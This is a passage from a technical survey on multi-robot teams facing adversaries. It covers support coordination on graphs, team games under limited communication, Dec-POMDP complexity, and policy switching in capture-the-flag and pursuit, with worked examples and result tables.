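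Robots can also treat reporting as a separate task. In *BodyGuards* (2026), a fleet escorts a human operator through unknown territory with limited communication. The robots alternate between exploring and returning to report. They decide when to return by estimating how much the newly explored area could change the operator's shortest path.

### Fixed dangers and teammates who give cover

An opponent that must commit before the robots set out is easier to face. In *Contested Route Planning* (2025), the opponent chooses which edges to disrupt within a budget, and those edges stay disrupted throughout. Unlike the opponent at the fork, it cannot wait to see which way a robot has gone.

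Many planners assume that the dangerous edges are fixed and known, and work out how robots can help each other across. *Team Coordination on Graphs with State-Dependent Edge Cost* gives the example of a ladder, which two robots can climb together at the risk of a fall, or one can hold steady while the other climbs. In general, a robot at a suitable node lowers the cost of a risky edge for a teammate, but it has to spend time there. In *Team Coordination on Graphs* (2024), a central planner schedules every path and every act of support.

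The joint state graph can solve this problem exactly, but it soon becomes too large. Duggan, Goertz and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified Topological Autonomy for Long-Range Coordination (STALC)*, avoid this growth by counting robots. Their central planner decides how many robots are at each place at each time step, then assigns each robot a route, so the number of variables does not depend on team size. In one case, planning for ten robots across 51 places and 12 time steps needed 1,872 variables and took 3.7 seconds on average.

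STALC's robots have to reach a target without being detected by one or more observers, whose positions the planner knows only as a probability distribution. The planner builds a graph with areas of cover as nodes and the least visible paths between them as edges. A robot can watch over an edge while others cross it, which lowers that edge's weight, and robots can also cross exposed ground in formation. Once the routes are set, each robot steers itself, avoids obstacles and shares its short-term plans with the robots travelling alongside it.

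Duggan and colleagues compared their planner with other methods on a simplified version of the problem, using graphs of 5 to 50 nodes and teams of up to 200 robots. Their planner found the best plan in under five seconds every time. The joint state graph and a more conventional exact method became unusable as the graphs and teams grew. Duggan and colleagues also tested the learned planner from *Scaling Team Coordination on Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which needed separate training for each graph. Its plans fell further short of the best as teams grew and graphs became denser.

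They then drove real ground vehicles through a forest and an urban area, using a camera as the observer. For the forest, they scored protection as the sum of the fractions of each robot's route spent in cover, in formation and under a teammate's watch, so the maximum was 3.

| Forest run | Protection score |
|---|---|
| Two robots, partly in formation | 1.78 |
| Two robots taking turns to watch | 1.65 |
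| One robot | 0.85 |

Taking turns scored lower than moving in formation because the terrain blocked the watching robot's view for part of the way.

The observers never respond to the robots, so a fixed plan can be optimal. An observer who learned the plan could move to a place that overlooks the route, and neither the planning times nor the protection scores account for this.

### Adversaries that move at random

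*Multi-robot Graph Traversal with Support Coordination under Stochastically Moving Adversaries* (Limbu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models adversaries that move between the edges of a graph. At every step, each adversary stays on its edge with a known probability and otherwise moves to one of the neighbouring edges, all equally likely. Crossing an edge carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 more if an adversary is there and no teammate is giving cover.

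The planner cannot know where the adversaries will be, but it can forecast the risk. Suppose three edges form a triangle and one adversary, which stays put with probability 0.8, starts on edge A. The planner applies the movement rule once for each step ahead:

| | Chance of adversary on A | Chance on each other edge | Expected cost of crossing A | Expected cost of crossing another edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
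| Now | 1 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| One step ahead | 0.80 | 0.10 | 9 | 2 |
| Two steps ahead | 0.66 | 0.17 | 7.6 | 2.7 |

The adversaries move independently, so if several might be on an edge with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, there is a 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)… chance that at least one is there. The planner uses these forecasts to pick promising places to give cover from, favouring those near risky edges and on several robots' shortest paths. It then searches for the joint plan with the lowest objective value.

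In one example with five nodes, two robots and two adversaries, covering for each other lowered the team's expected cost by about 42%, from 21.20 to 12.30. Without cover, the robots waited for the danger to pass and finished one step later. Both plans used the same forecast, so the reduction came from cover rather than forecasting.

A better test of the forecast compares the planner that uses it with one that gives cover only on edges that are dangerous at the start. Limbu and colleagues ran two to four robots against four adversaries on graphs of up to 20 nodes. When the adversaries moved, planning with the forecast gave the lowest expected cost of all the methods for choosing where to give cover, although on five-node graphs choosing at random worked about as well. When the adversaries stood still, the methods performed alike.

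Expected costs were close to the costs in simulated runs. With two robots, four adversaries and an even chance of staying, for instance, the expected cost was 8.06 and the simulated average was 7.93. The simulated adversaries followed exactly the rule that the planner assumed.

The search plans at the start and does not react to where the adversaries go. Each robot could therefore carry its own timetable and give cover at set times, as long as nothing delayed a teammate. An opponent who knew the timetable could go to the crossings without cover. Limbu and colleagues name strategic adversaries and decentralised coordination as future work.

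Some opponents reason predictably. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026) consider a single traveller, such as a convoy, that collects a payoff at each new node. At each turn, the opponent can cut the payoff at one neighbouring node by 30%. One type of opponent targets the best node, while the other expects the traveller to avoid that node and targets the second best. The traveller starts with no opinion about which type it faces and updates its belief after each payoff. This lets it exploit the opponent's habit, whereas Berneburg and colleagues' robots prepare for the worst reply. The drawback is that an opponent may follow neither habit.

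### Learning to handle new positions

Hu, Limbu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Coordinated Maneuver in Adversarial Environments*, trained a central policy that did not need to replan each time the danger appeared somewhere else. The robots travel along a single route, where adversaries appear at random positions that the robots can see. Each adversary makes the stretch around it risky. A robot inside that stretch can guard against the adversary by slowing down, which lowers the risk to every robot there by up to 60% when it stops completely.

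A robot on its own should never slow down to guard, because the extra time in danger outweighs the protection. The risk it collects per unit of distance at speed v is proportional to 0.4/v + 0.2, which, for a top speed of 3, is 0.33 at full speed and 0.47 at half speed. With two robots, the policy learned to have one stop at the edge of the risky stretch, where there is little danger, and guard while the other crossed at full speed. They then swapped roles.

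Hu and colleagues compared the policy with a general-purpose solver, which they limited to ten minutes, and with robots that each chose greedily. The table gives the cost for three robots.

| Adversaries | Robots choosing greedily | Solver | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.94 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| Two, with overlapping zones | 20.18 | 8.03 | 8.22 |
| Three, with overlapping zones | 44.70 | 30.32 | 26.87 |

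The greedy robots' costs were between 1.7 and 2.5 times those of the learned team. Part of that gap arises because the greedy robots did not plan ahead, which a robot could do even when acting on its own. The figures therefore overstate the disadvantage of deciding separately.

When Hu and colleagues moved an adversary mid-run, the robots adjusted at once, whereas the solver would have had to start again. However, training had covered every possible adversary position, and the adversaries did not choose their positions in response to the robots. Hu and colleagues left a version that runs separately on each robot for future work.

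Later research has looked more closely at how learned teams cope with unfamiliar conditions. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) also trains a central coordinator, this time for a mixed fleet of firefighting aircraft. A coordinator trained on two mission scenarios matched those trained on only one when tested on their own scenario, and clearly beat them when tested on both. It had perfect, real-time information, and its opponent was a wildfire, which spreads unpredictably but does not plan. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) goes further by training robots for new surroundings, unfamiliar teammates and different team sizes together, although their task is pursuit.

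## Teammates who see different things

The robots in Berneburg and colleagues' game all saw the whole map and every change the opponent made. Robots that rely on their own sensors often see different things, so one may lack a fact that its teammate has, which can put the team at a disadvantage against an opponent.

An intruder hides in one of two rooms, A or B. It knows the robots' strategy but not their random draws. A scout and a searcher then each choose a room to enter, and they catch the intruder only if both choose its room. Just before they go in, the scout has an even chance of glimpsing the intruder. The searcher sees nothing, and the scout may have no way to tell the searcher what it saw.

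### Three degrees of communication

Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguish three situations for a team that faces one adversary:

- The teammates communicate before and during the game. Celli and Gatti model this as a mediator that receives everything the teammates observe and recommends an action to each.
- They communicate only beforehand. They draw a joint plan at random, and each carries out its own part, as robots with a shared seed can do.
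- They do not communicate at all, and each randomises alone. The best they can do is a team-maxmin strategy.

If a scout with a radio glimpses the intruder, it tells its teammates which room to search, and the team is certain to catch the intruder. If it sees nothing, the robots pick a room together at random and succeed half the time. The scout glimpses the intruder half the time, so the team guarantees a capture probability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

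With only a joint plan, both robots go to the same room, chosen at random using the seed, and the scout departs from the plan if it sees the intruder in the other room. The guarantee is 1/2. No plan can do better against an intruder that picks its room by tossing a coin, because the searcher has to be in the right room and has no information about which room that is.

With neither, let the searcher choose room A with probability q, and let a scout that has seen nothing choose it with probability s. The team's chance of a catch is q(1 + s)/2 if the intruder is in A and (1 − q)(2 − s)/2 if it is in B. For any s, the best q makes these chances equal, which gives q = (2 − s)/3 and a guarantee of (2 − s)(1 + s)/6. The guarantee is largest at s = 1/2, where it equals 3/8.

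The same calculation works for any chance of a glimpse:

| Scout's chance of a glimpse | Communication during play | Plan drawn beforehand | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, which is the earlier game where both robots must be at the same door, a seed helps as much as a radio. In the last row, only a radio helps.

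The middle column does not change, so a team with a seed but no radio gains nothing from the scout's sensor. The seed gives both robots the same number, but that number is unrelated to where the intruder is hiding. If the number sends them to A and the scout sees the intruder in B, the scout knows its teammate is going to the wrong room but cannot redirect it.

### Signals that the intruder can read

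Robots without a radio can still inform each other by moving. If the searcher can watch the scout before choosing a room, it can follow the scout, and the team returns to 3/4.

If the intruder can also see which way the scout turns and then change rooms, it will go to the other room, and a searcher that always follows the scout will never help to catch it. The team can still guarantee a 1/2 chance of catching it by letting the seed choose the final room, regardless of the scout's turn. It can't do better, because the intruder can toss a coin for its final room after the scout has turned.

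A visible signal is more useful when the scout has learned something the intruder does not know. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits the same two robots. Suppose the scout discovers which of two exits is unlocked, then turns left or right in full view. The searcher and the intruder each pick an exit. The team wins only if the searcher picks the unlocked exit and the intruder picks the locked one.

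If a left turn always meant exit A, the intruder would understand it as well as the searcher did, and the team would never win. If the turn meant nothing, the searcher and the intruder would both have to guess, and the team would win a quarter of the time, the best it can do without shared randomness.

With a shared coin flip, the robots can agree that a left turn means exit A on heads and exit B on tails. The searcher then always picks the right exit, while the intruder still has to guess, so the team wins half the time. The flip acts as an encryption key, so an intruder that learned the result would win every time.

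### Worst cases and random games

Celli and Gatti measure how much a team loses when it cannot communicate, using games that include a spy, a teammate that sees the adversary's choice but makes none itself. The adversary picks one of m options, and the other teammates must all match it. They always succeed if the spy can talk to them. If it can't, they face the same problem as with the m doors, where r teammates succeed with probability 1/m if they share a plan and 1/mʳ if each picks independently at random.

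The worst case grows with L, the number of ways the game can end:

| Comparison | Ratio in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Communication during play against a prior plan | At least √L |
| Prior plan against neither | At least L/4 |
| Communication during play against neither | At least L/2 |

A game with a spy, three searchers and two rooms has 16 endings. The team scores 1 if the searchers can communicate, 1/2 if they can only agree on a plan beforehand, and 1/8 if they can do neither.

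Celli and Gatti also generated random games with two teammates and an adversary, two actions at every decision and payoffs between 0 and 1. In games with 2,048 endings, a team's payoff with communication can be more than 45 times its payoff with a prior plan in the worst case, but the average ratio was below 2. The average hardly rose with the size of the game, but it did rise when players could tell fewer situations apart. As in Basilico and colleagues' random games, the average probably understates the loss for robots whose actions must match exactly.

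### How private observations make planning harder

When each side is a single player that remembers everything it has seen, a linear program finds the best strategies in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which lists every possible course of play. Celli and Gatti prove that planning is no harder for a team that can communicate freely during play, because the mediator they communicate through acts as a single player. If teammates can only agree on a plan beforehand, the problem is NP-hard, even for a team of two.

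Game trees grow exponentially with the number of steps. A Dec-POMDP describes the same task much more briefly, using its states and probabilities. Except in its first row, the next table shows how hard each problem is relative to the length of this shorter description. "Complete" means as hard as any problem in the class.

| Problem | Complexity | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Two players with opposed interests, given as a payoff table or tree | Polynomial time | A linear program is enough |
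| One planner that sees only part of the state | PSPACE-complete | The planner has to act on a belief about the state |
| Two or more robots with private observations (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete | The robots have no belief in common |
| Two competing teams of two or more robots each | NEXP^NP-complete | The plan has to survive every reply |

The second and third rows come from Bernstein and colleagues, who report the earlier result for a single planner and prove the one for teams. Both apply when the task has fewer steps than states. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It is provably larger than the class of polynomial-time problems, so no fast method can solve every Dec-POMDP exactly. This is a stronger result than NP-hardness, which rules out fast methods only if P and NP differ.

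A single planner can condense its past observations into one belief, a probability for each state, and use it to choose the next action. Two robots with different observations hold different beliefs, and neither knows the other's. They therefore have to agree in advance what each will do after every possible history, meaning every sequence of observations it could receive. A robot that receives one of two observations at each step needs instructions for 1,023 histories in a ten-step task. If it has two actions to choose from at each step, it has 2¹⁰²³ possible local policies.

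Bernstein and colleagues' proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two robots. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a huge grid so that all neighbours match. In the task, each robot receives a grid position, one binary digit at a time, and then names the tile there. The robots earn a good reward only if their answers fit together. Neither knows the other's position, so they must agree on a complete tiling beforehand. A grid of over a million squares takes only 20 binary digits to address, so a short task can require an enormous plan.

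Goldsmith and Mundhenk add a second team in *Competition adds complexity*. In their version, the first team needs a tiling whose last row the other team cannot use as the first row of a tiling of its own. Checking the first team's plan requires a search through the opponents' possible replies, and the extra "NP" in the table stands for this search.

Their result concerns whether one of two equal-sized teams can guarantee a positive expected reward over a limited number of steps when each member follows a deterministic policy based on its own observations. It does not cover the random strategies that a robot team would often want. A team facing a single opponent falls between the last two rows. This case is at least as hard as a Dec-POMDP, because the opponent might be irrelevant, and no harder than the game between two teams, because an opponent's partner might do nothing. Allen, in *Complexity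 of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, obtains the same class for two teams under one particular definition of rational competition.

These are worst-case results, and some restrictions make planning much easier. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that planning for cooperating robots is only NP-complete if each robot acts only on its latest observation. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) give polynomial-time algorithms for two useful kinds of goal-directed task. They also find that communication does not lower the worst-case complexity of any class they study. Celli and Gatti's easier case depends on teammates reporting everything they see, with no penalty for communicating.

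### One player that gives conditional orders

One way to compute a joint plan is to replace the team with an imaginary coordinator that knows only what all the robots know. The coordinator cannot see the scout's glimpse, so it issues a prescription, an instruction for every private observation a robot might have. In the two-room example, a prescription could be:

- Searcher: go to A.
- Scout: go to A if you see nothing or see the intruder in A, and go to B if you see it in B.

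The searcher has two possible instructions and the scout has 2³ = 8, which makes 16 prescriptions. The best strategy chooses the prescription above or its mirror image with equal probability, and guarantees 1/2. The robots don't need a real coordinator, because they can draw the prescriptions from a shared seed and do the coordinator's calculations themselves.

Prescriptions also let robots learn from each other's visible moves. If the searcher sees the scout turn towards B, it can conclude from the prescription above that the scout has seen the intruder there. The intruder sees the same turn but does not know which prescription the robots drew.

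Without this device, a computer that treated the team as one player would have to give that player a faulty memory. The player would know about the glimpse when moving the scout and forget it when moving the searcher. Zhang notes that a team that can always communicate is equivalent to a player with a perfect memory, while a team that communicates only beforehand is equivalent to a forgetful one. Carminati and colleagues prove that the coordinator's game is equivalent to the original. Since the coordinator also never forgets anything, standard methods for two-player games apply.

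The cost lies in the number of prescriptions. If the scout's sensor had 20 possible readings instead of three, the team would have 2²¹, or about two million. The solver of Carminati and colleagues takes time that grows as

N (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹

for each round of calculation, where N is the number of positions in the game tree, b is the largest number of actions at any point, and k measures how much teammates' information differs. When they all know the same things, k is 1. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some exponential growth with k is unavoidable.

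The solver saves space by merging positions where the team holds the same belief. *Team Belief DAG* (2022), which describes an earlier version of the method, shows that a full tree of prescriptions can be exponentially larger than the merged structure. In one dice game with 27,622 positions, the tree had about 71 million nodes, while the merged structure had 91,858 for the team.

Carminati and colleagues compared their solver with another that adds joint plans one at a time. The table shows how long each took, including preparation, to solve games between two teammates and one opponent to within an error of 0.001. Kuhn and Leduc poker are simplified forms of poker.

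| Game | Positions | k | Prescriptions | Adding joint plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 1,299,005 | 4 | 29 seconds | Over 6 hours |
| Liar's dice | 524,225 | 8 | 86 seconds | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 71 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | 0.9 seconds |

The first method solved a game with 1.3 million positions in half a minute but ran out of memory on one with 33,001. Players in the smaller game hold more information that their teammates lack.

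Both results are modest by the standards of robotics. If two robots have five moves each, a tree of 1.3 million positions covers only four steps, even without an opponent. A robot also receives new readings at every step, whereas a card player receives one private card. Sharing observations regularly would give the robots the same information again, but the gaps between reports have to be short. Bernstein and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm for teams that share what they know every K steps, but its state space grows doubly exponentially with K.

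Solving the game this way also requires a model of it. Garrido-Merchán notes that a related conversion, which turns a Dec-POMDP into a problem for a single planner, needs the probabilities of every transition and observation. The conversion therefore suits planning, and can be used for learning only under further assumptions.

### Adding joint plans one at a time

The second method in the table avoids listing every joint plan. Celli and Gatti's version works as follows:

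1. Start with an opponent that moves at random.
2. Find the joint plan that does best against the opponent's current strategy, and add it to a list.
3. Solve the small game in which the team can mix only the plans on the list. This produces a new strategy for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the best plan is already on the list.

In the two-room example, the first plan might send both robots to A unless the scout sees the intruder in B. The intruder responds by always hiding in B, so the next plan sends both robots to B unless the scout sees the intruder in A. The team then chooses between the two plans with equal probability, and the intruder does the same with the two rooms. No other plan catches this intruder more than half the time, so the search stops.

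Celli and Gatti prove that the team never needs to mix more joint plans than the opponent has sequences of moves. The mix can therefore stay small even when the number of possible plans is enormous, which explains the fast times for Kuhn poker.

Step 2, finding the best plan against a fixed opponent, is the difficult one because teammates have private observations, as in a Dec-POMDP. Celli and Gatti show that even finding a near-optimal plan is hard in general. Their program solved random games with more than 2,000 endings within an hour. When teammates could communicate during play, which makes the team a single player, the limit was above 16,000 endings.

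For larger games, a program can learn a good reply by reinforcement learning instead of calculating the best one. Aggarwal and How do this in *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) for capture-the-flag on a graph, with two or three attackers against two defenders. In one map, three corridors lead to possible flag positions. The defenders know from the start which position is right, but the attackers cannot tell until they reach a certain line. Aggarwal and How describe solving the general game exactly as intractable.

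The attackers begin with estimated probabilities for the flag's position, and an opponent that knows these estimates can exploit them. Aggarwal and How therefore train the attackers to minimise their regret, the gap between what they achieve and what they could have achieved had they known where the flag was. The training targets the worst case among the reasonably likely positions. In their experiments, the resulting strategies did substantially better in the worst position than strategies based on the assumption that the estimates were correct.

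Unlike in the two-room example, the missing information here is between the two sides, not between teammates, because Aggarwal and How let the attackers' policy depend on the whole team's observations. These attackers could still lose to a better-trained opponent, as could the pursuers trained against a pool of evaders.

### Gradient methods and where they stop

Teams that randomise separately need other methods, because the best separate strategy is hard to find even in a single-move game. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, settle for a Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm scores each team strategy against the opponent's most damaging reply, then gradually shifts every teammate's probabilities to improve this score. When small shifts no longer help much, a linear program finds an opponent strategy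 that completes an approximate equilibrium. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

A Nash equilibrium can leave a team stuck, as it did when both robots always stood at door B. The same can happen if a second searcher joins the two-room team and all three robots must enter the right room. If both searchers always go to A and the intruder always hides in B, no robot can help by switching alone, so a gradient method that starts there won't move. If instead each searcher tossed its own coin, and the scout followed any glimpse and otherwise tossed a coin too, the team would guarantee a 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 chance of success.

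With only one searcher, the team would not stay stuck at zero, because a searcher that switched to B would succeed whenever the scout had seen the intruder. Whether a gradient method gets stuck can therefore depend on small details of the task, including the size of the team.

In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) construct a game between two teammates and an adversary in which the only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities, so a computer that stores ordinary fractions can only approximate it. They also report that later work extended the polynomial-time result to adversarial team Markov games, where the players' actions in each state determine the rewards and the chances of reaching the next state. The extended result again concerns approximate Nash equilibria, which can be much worse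 for the team than the best separate strategies.

In a Markov game, every player sees the current state. The extension therefore covers a patrol or chase in which every robot sees the full state, but not the case of the scout and the searcher, who see different things.

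## Opponents that switch tactics

Robots with different observations can rarely compute an exact plan for a long task. It is easier to prepare for a few tactics that the opponent is likely to use, and let the robots work out during the task which one they face. Hoang and colleagues built a decentralised team this way, first finding a good response to each known tactic and then optimising when each robot should switch between responses.

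The test game is capture the flag, with two or three robots on each side. A line divides the field, and each half has ten vantage points, one of which holds a flag. A team knows where its own flag is but has to search for the other one. Capturing it ends the game, and the capturing team gains 500 points while the other loses 500. A team also gains 10 points for tagging an opponent and loses 10 when one of its own robots is tagged. Each robot loses a point every time step.

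### Actions of unequal length

In an ordinary Dec-POMDP, every robot chooses an action at every step. Hoang and colleagues use macro-actions instead. A macro-action is a small program that can run for many steps. It consists of a rule for when a robot may start it, a policy that controls the robot while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. The robots have four kinds:

- Move drives to a chosen vantage point.
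- Sentry patrols three vantage points in a loop.
- Pincer sends each robot to its own vantage point and then to a common target, so that two or three robots arrive from different sides.
- Tag catches a nearby opponent in the robot's own half.

Macro-actions leave far fewer decisions to plan. In the ten-step task described earlier, a robot needed instructions for 1,023 histories. If each macro-action lasted five steps and ended with one of two observations, the robot would need instructions for only three histories.

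Macro-actions end at different times, so the robots make their decisions without waiting for one another. After each macro-action, a robot reduces what its sensors have detected to answers to six yes/no questions, such as whether the enemy flag is in sight and whether a teammate has signalled a pincer.

### One controller for each enemy tactic

Each robot's response to a tactic is a finite-state controller whose few nodes serve as the robot's memory. At each node, one set of probabilities determines the next macro-action and another determines the next node.

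Hoang and colleagues have no formula for how a game will unfold, but they can simulate it. They find the probabilities by cross-entropy search:

1. Draw many random settings for the controllers of the whole team.
2. Simulate games with each setting against one enemy tactic, and record the score.
3. Keep the settings that scored best, and adjust the random draw to favour settings like them.
4. Repeat until the scores stop improving.

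This planning is centralised because the search uses the whole team's score. During the game, each robot runs its own controller on its own observations.

The experiment has four hand-written enemy tactics: three defenders, two defenders and an attacker, one defender and two attackers, and three attackers. Each robot therefore has four controllers.

### Joining the controllers

Hoang and colleagues let a robot change its response by adding links from the nodes of each controller to the nodes of the others. If each of the four controllers had five nodes, a robot would have 4 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 300 possible links. A second cross-entropy search sets the probability of following each link and leaves the original controllers unchanged.

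The search needs opponents that change tactics too. Hoang and colleagues model them in the same way, as four tactics joined by links, with probabilities u that govern the switches. The team does not know u, so the designers assume a distribution over its possible values and draw m samples from it. If L(w, u) is the team's score when its own links have probabilities w, the search solves

max over w of (1/m) Σ L(w, u⁽ⁱ⁾),

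where the sum runs over the sampled opponents. The result is the policy with the best average score against them.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem of Hoang and colleagues concerns opponents outside the sample. In plain words, the joined controllers will probably score almost as well, averaged over the whole distribution of opponents, as the best possible choice of links. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

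2 √( (ε + ln(16m/δ)) / (2m − 1) ),

where ε limits how far the search's final draws are from an even choice among the optimal settings. The printed inequality treats L as a loss to be minimised. For a score, its direction has to be reversed, since otherwise it says only that the search cannot beat the best choice by more than this margin.

If scores run from 0 to 1, the search is perfect (ε = 0) and δ is 5%, the shortfall is at most 0.46 with 100 sampled opponents and 0.055 with 10,000. A useful guarantee therefore takes many samples.

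The theorem makes a strong assumption about the search, because the measure behind ε is finite only if the search eventually proposes only optimal settings. It also assumes that real opponents come from the distribution that the designers chose. "Best" means the best way of linking these particular controllers, and a different set of controllers might do better.

### Scores in simulation and a run with real robots

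The next table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated games. In the last column, each opponent switches tactics independently, with fixed probabilities.

| Team's policy | Three defenders | Two defenders, one attacker | One defender, two attackers | Three attackers | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to three defenders | 481 | 406 | 184 | 127 | 330 |
| Response to two defenders, one attacker | 450 | 439 | 192 | 97 | 295 |
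| Response to one defender, two attackers | 296 | 139 | 374 | 190 | 264 |
| Response to three attackers | 323 | 219 | 353 | 375 | 310 |
| Joined controllers | 469 | 400 | 333 | 301 | 387 |

The response designed for each fixed tactic scored best against it, but every response did much worse against at least one other tactic. The joined controllers scored 57 points more against the switching opponents than any single response. Against a fixed tactic, they scored 12 to 74 points less than the response designed for it.

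The policy in the last row had trained on the same switching probabilities that it faced in the test. Hoang and colleagues also compared it with a policy trained on a range of probabilities, testing both against six new switching opponents. The first scored 384 to 390 and the second 386 to 394. Training on a range added only two to five points, perhaps because all six opponents chose from the same four tactics.

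In the hardware test, three wheeled robots with cameras and laser scanners played against two defenders. One attacker blocked a defender so that a teammate could get past. Later, two attackers closed in on the flag, and when a defender returned, one retreated while the other took the flag behind it. The defenders followed fixed routes on the left and right throughout, so the attackers had no change of tactics to detect. Hoang and colleagues describe a single run and give no success rate.

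### The average opponent and the worst one

An opponent that knew the joined controllers could attack with all three robots throughout, rather than switch tactics at random, and hold the team to 301 points instead of 387. A cleverer switching rule, or a tactic outside the library, might reduce the score further. Optimising the average does not protect against this, because good results against other opponents can offset a bad result against one.

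Based on the table, a worst-case plan would have the robots use a shared random seed before each game to choose the joined controllers 61% of the time and the response to three attackers 39% of the time. They would then score at least 330 on average against each of the four fixed tactics, and no other mixture of the five policies guarantees more. However, their average against the switching opponents would fall from 387 to 357. The guarantee covers only the four fixed tactics, so it is not the maxmin value of the whole game.

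### When robots notice a switch at different times

Each robot in the team decides for itself when the opponent has changed tactics, so one robot may switch while its teammate is still following the old response. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) studies a game in which two teammates score only if both match the opponent's action. A hypothetical version of this game with many steps shows how noticing the change separately can hurt the team.

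An opponent attacks door A or door B, and two robots score a point in each step when both are at the door under attack. When the opponent changes doors, both robots start at the old door. After each step, a robot at the wrong door has an even chance of noticing, independently of its teammate, and if it notices, it changes doors before the next step.

| Step after the change | Neither robot has moved | Only one has moved | Both have moved | A planner with both robots' observations has moved them |
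|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 3/8 | 9/16 | 15/16 |
| 4 | 1/64 | 7/32 | 49/64 | 63/64 |

The planner loses 1.33 steps on average because it needs only one robot to notice the switch, while the separate robots lose 2.67 because both must notice it.

A reactive opponent can make this worse by changing doors more often. If it changes every three steps, the separate robots are both at the correct door 31% of the time in the long run, compared with 57% for the planner. Against an opponent this fast, the separate robots would do better to ignore it and let a shared seed pick a door at every step, which would put them both at the correct door half the time.

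Hoang and colleagues' joint search partly accounts for this problem, because the simulated score falls whenever mismatched responses hurt the team. The robots can also see one another's pincer signals. But the experiments do not measure how often robots responded to different tactics at the same time, or compare the method with a central planner.

Other researchers have proposed ways to keep teammates' beliefs consistent. In *Cost of Structural Learning Under Censored Feedback* (2026), every agent runs a copy of the same planner, and the agents exchange and merge beliefs when agreed events occur. Agents with the same belief then compute the same joint plan without negotiating. In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2018), robots coordinate without messages. Two robots that see each other and know each other's field of view can work out which objects they both see, and base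 a joint choice on those objects alone. If only one of them had seen a change of tactics, they could not jointly respond to it until both had.

### Choosing a policy by simulating ahead

A team can also avoid the problem by using policies that don't need a matching partner. In *Decentralized Multi-Policy Decision Making for Communication Constrained Multi-Robot Coordination*, Krogius, Haggenmiller and Olson (2020) give each robot three simple policies for searching a building:

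- Hallway Patrol follows corridors and turns at random at junctions.
- Belief Gobbling moves to the neighbouring place where the target is most likely to be.
- Seeker heads for the place with the highest ratio of probability to distance.

This approach is called multi-policy decision making. At every step, each robot simulates the rest of the search 50 times for each policy, up to 150 steps ahead, and follows the policy that finishes soonest on average. In the simulations, it assumes teammates it has recently heard from will choose the same policy as itself. It assumes silent teammates choose at random, and keeps a small set of guesses about where they might be. The robots broadcast their beliefs but never have to agree on a policy, so planning continues when the radio fails.

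Krogius and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with robots searching for an evader that knows where they all are and moves away when one comes within two steps. The robots cannot see the evader from a distance and have to trap it between them. The tests covered four maps and five levels of communication, including none. They mainly compared the method with a tree search in which each robot planned its own moves and treated its teammates' announced plans as fixed.

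On the two maps used during development, the multi-policy robots did best at every level of communication. On the two new maps, they usually came first or second, though the tree search beat them on the museum map when communication was fairly reliable. Even when only 20% of messages got through, all three robots often chose the same policy.

These results suggest that the method tolerates lost messages. They are weaker evidence about how it handles reactive adversaries, because the evader follows one simple rule and the robots use a model of the evader to update their beliefs. An evader that knew the three policies could look for a route that all of them tend to miss.

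### Recognising the opponent too late

Both designs so far choose policies by their effect on the score. A more obvious method is to identify the opponent and play the response trained for it. Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* with two pursuing drones that share everything they see. One flies above the buildings and searches, while the other flies lower and can catch the evader. Their library has responses to a basic evader and to an evader trained to beat the first response. The table shows how often the pursuers won.

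| Evader | Starting response | No switching | Switching by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Correct | 80% | 80% |
| Basic | Wrong | 10% | 18% |
| Trained | Correct | 60% | 45% |
| Trained | Wrong | 3% | 28% |

Switching helped pursuers that started with the wrong response, but it could also make them abandon the correct one. The classifier was 98% accurate in training but recognised the evader more slowly in use. None of its training games included a change of response halfway through.

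A follow-up, *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026), used nine evaders and nine responses to compare classifiers with a selector trained only to win. The selector scored 11.2% higher than a classifier trained on games with switching, and 19.8% higher than one trained without them. Late in the chase, the selector chose the response paired with the true evader no more often than chance.

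Kalanther and colleagues then told the pursuers, after a delay, which evader they faced, and had them play the response paired with that evader from then on. The score fell quickly as the delay grew, and with long delays it was below the selector's, even though the identification was perfect. The paired response had learned to play from the start of a game, so after a delay it had to continue from positions that might never have come up in training. This supports Hoang and colleagues' decision to optimise the links for the score instead of correct identification.

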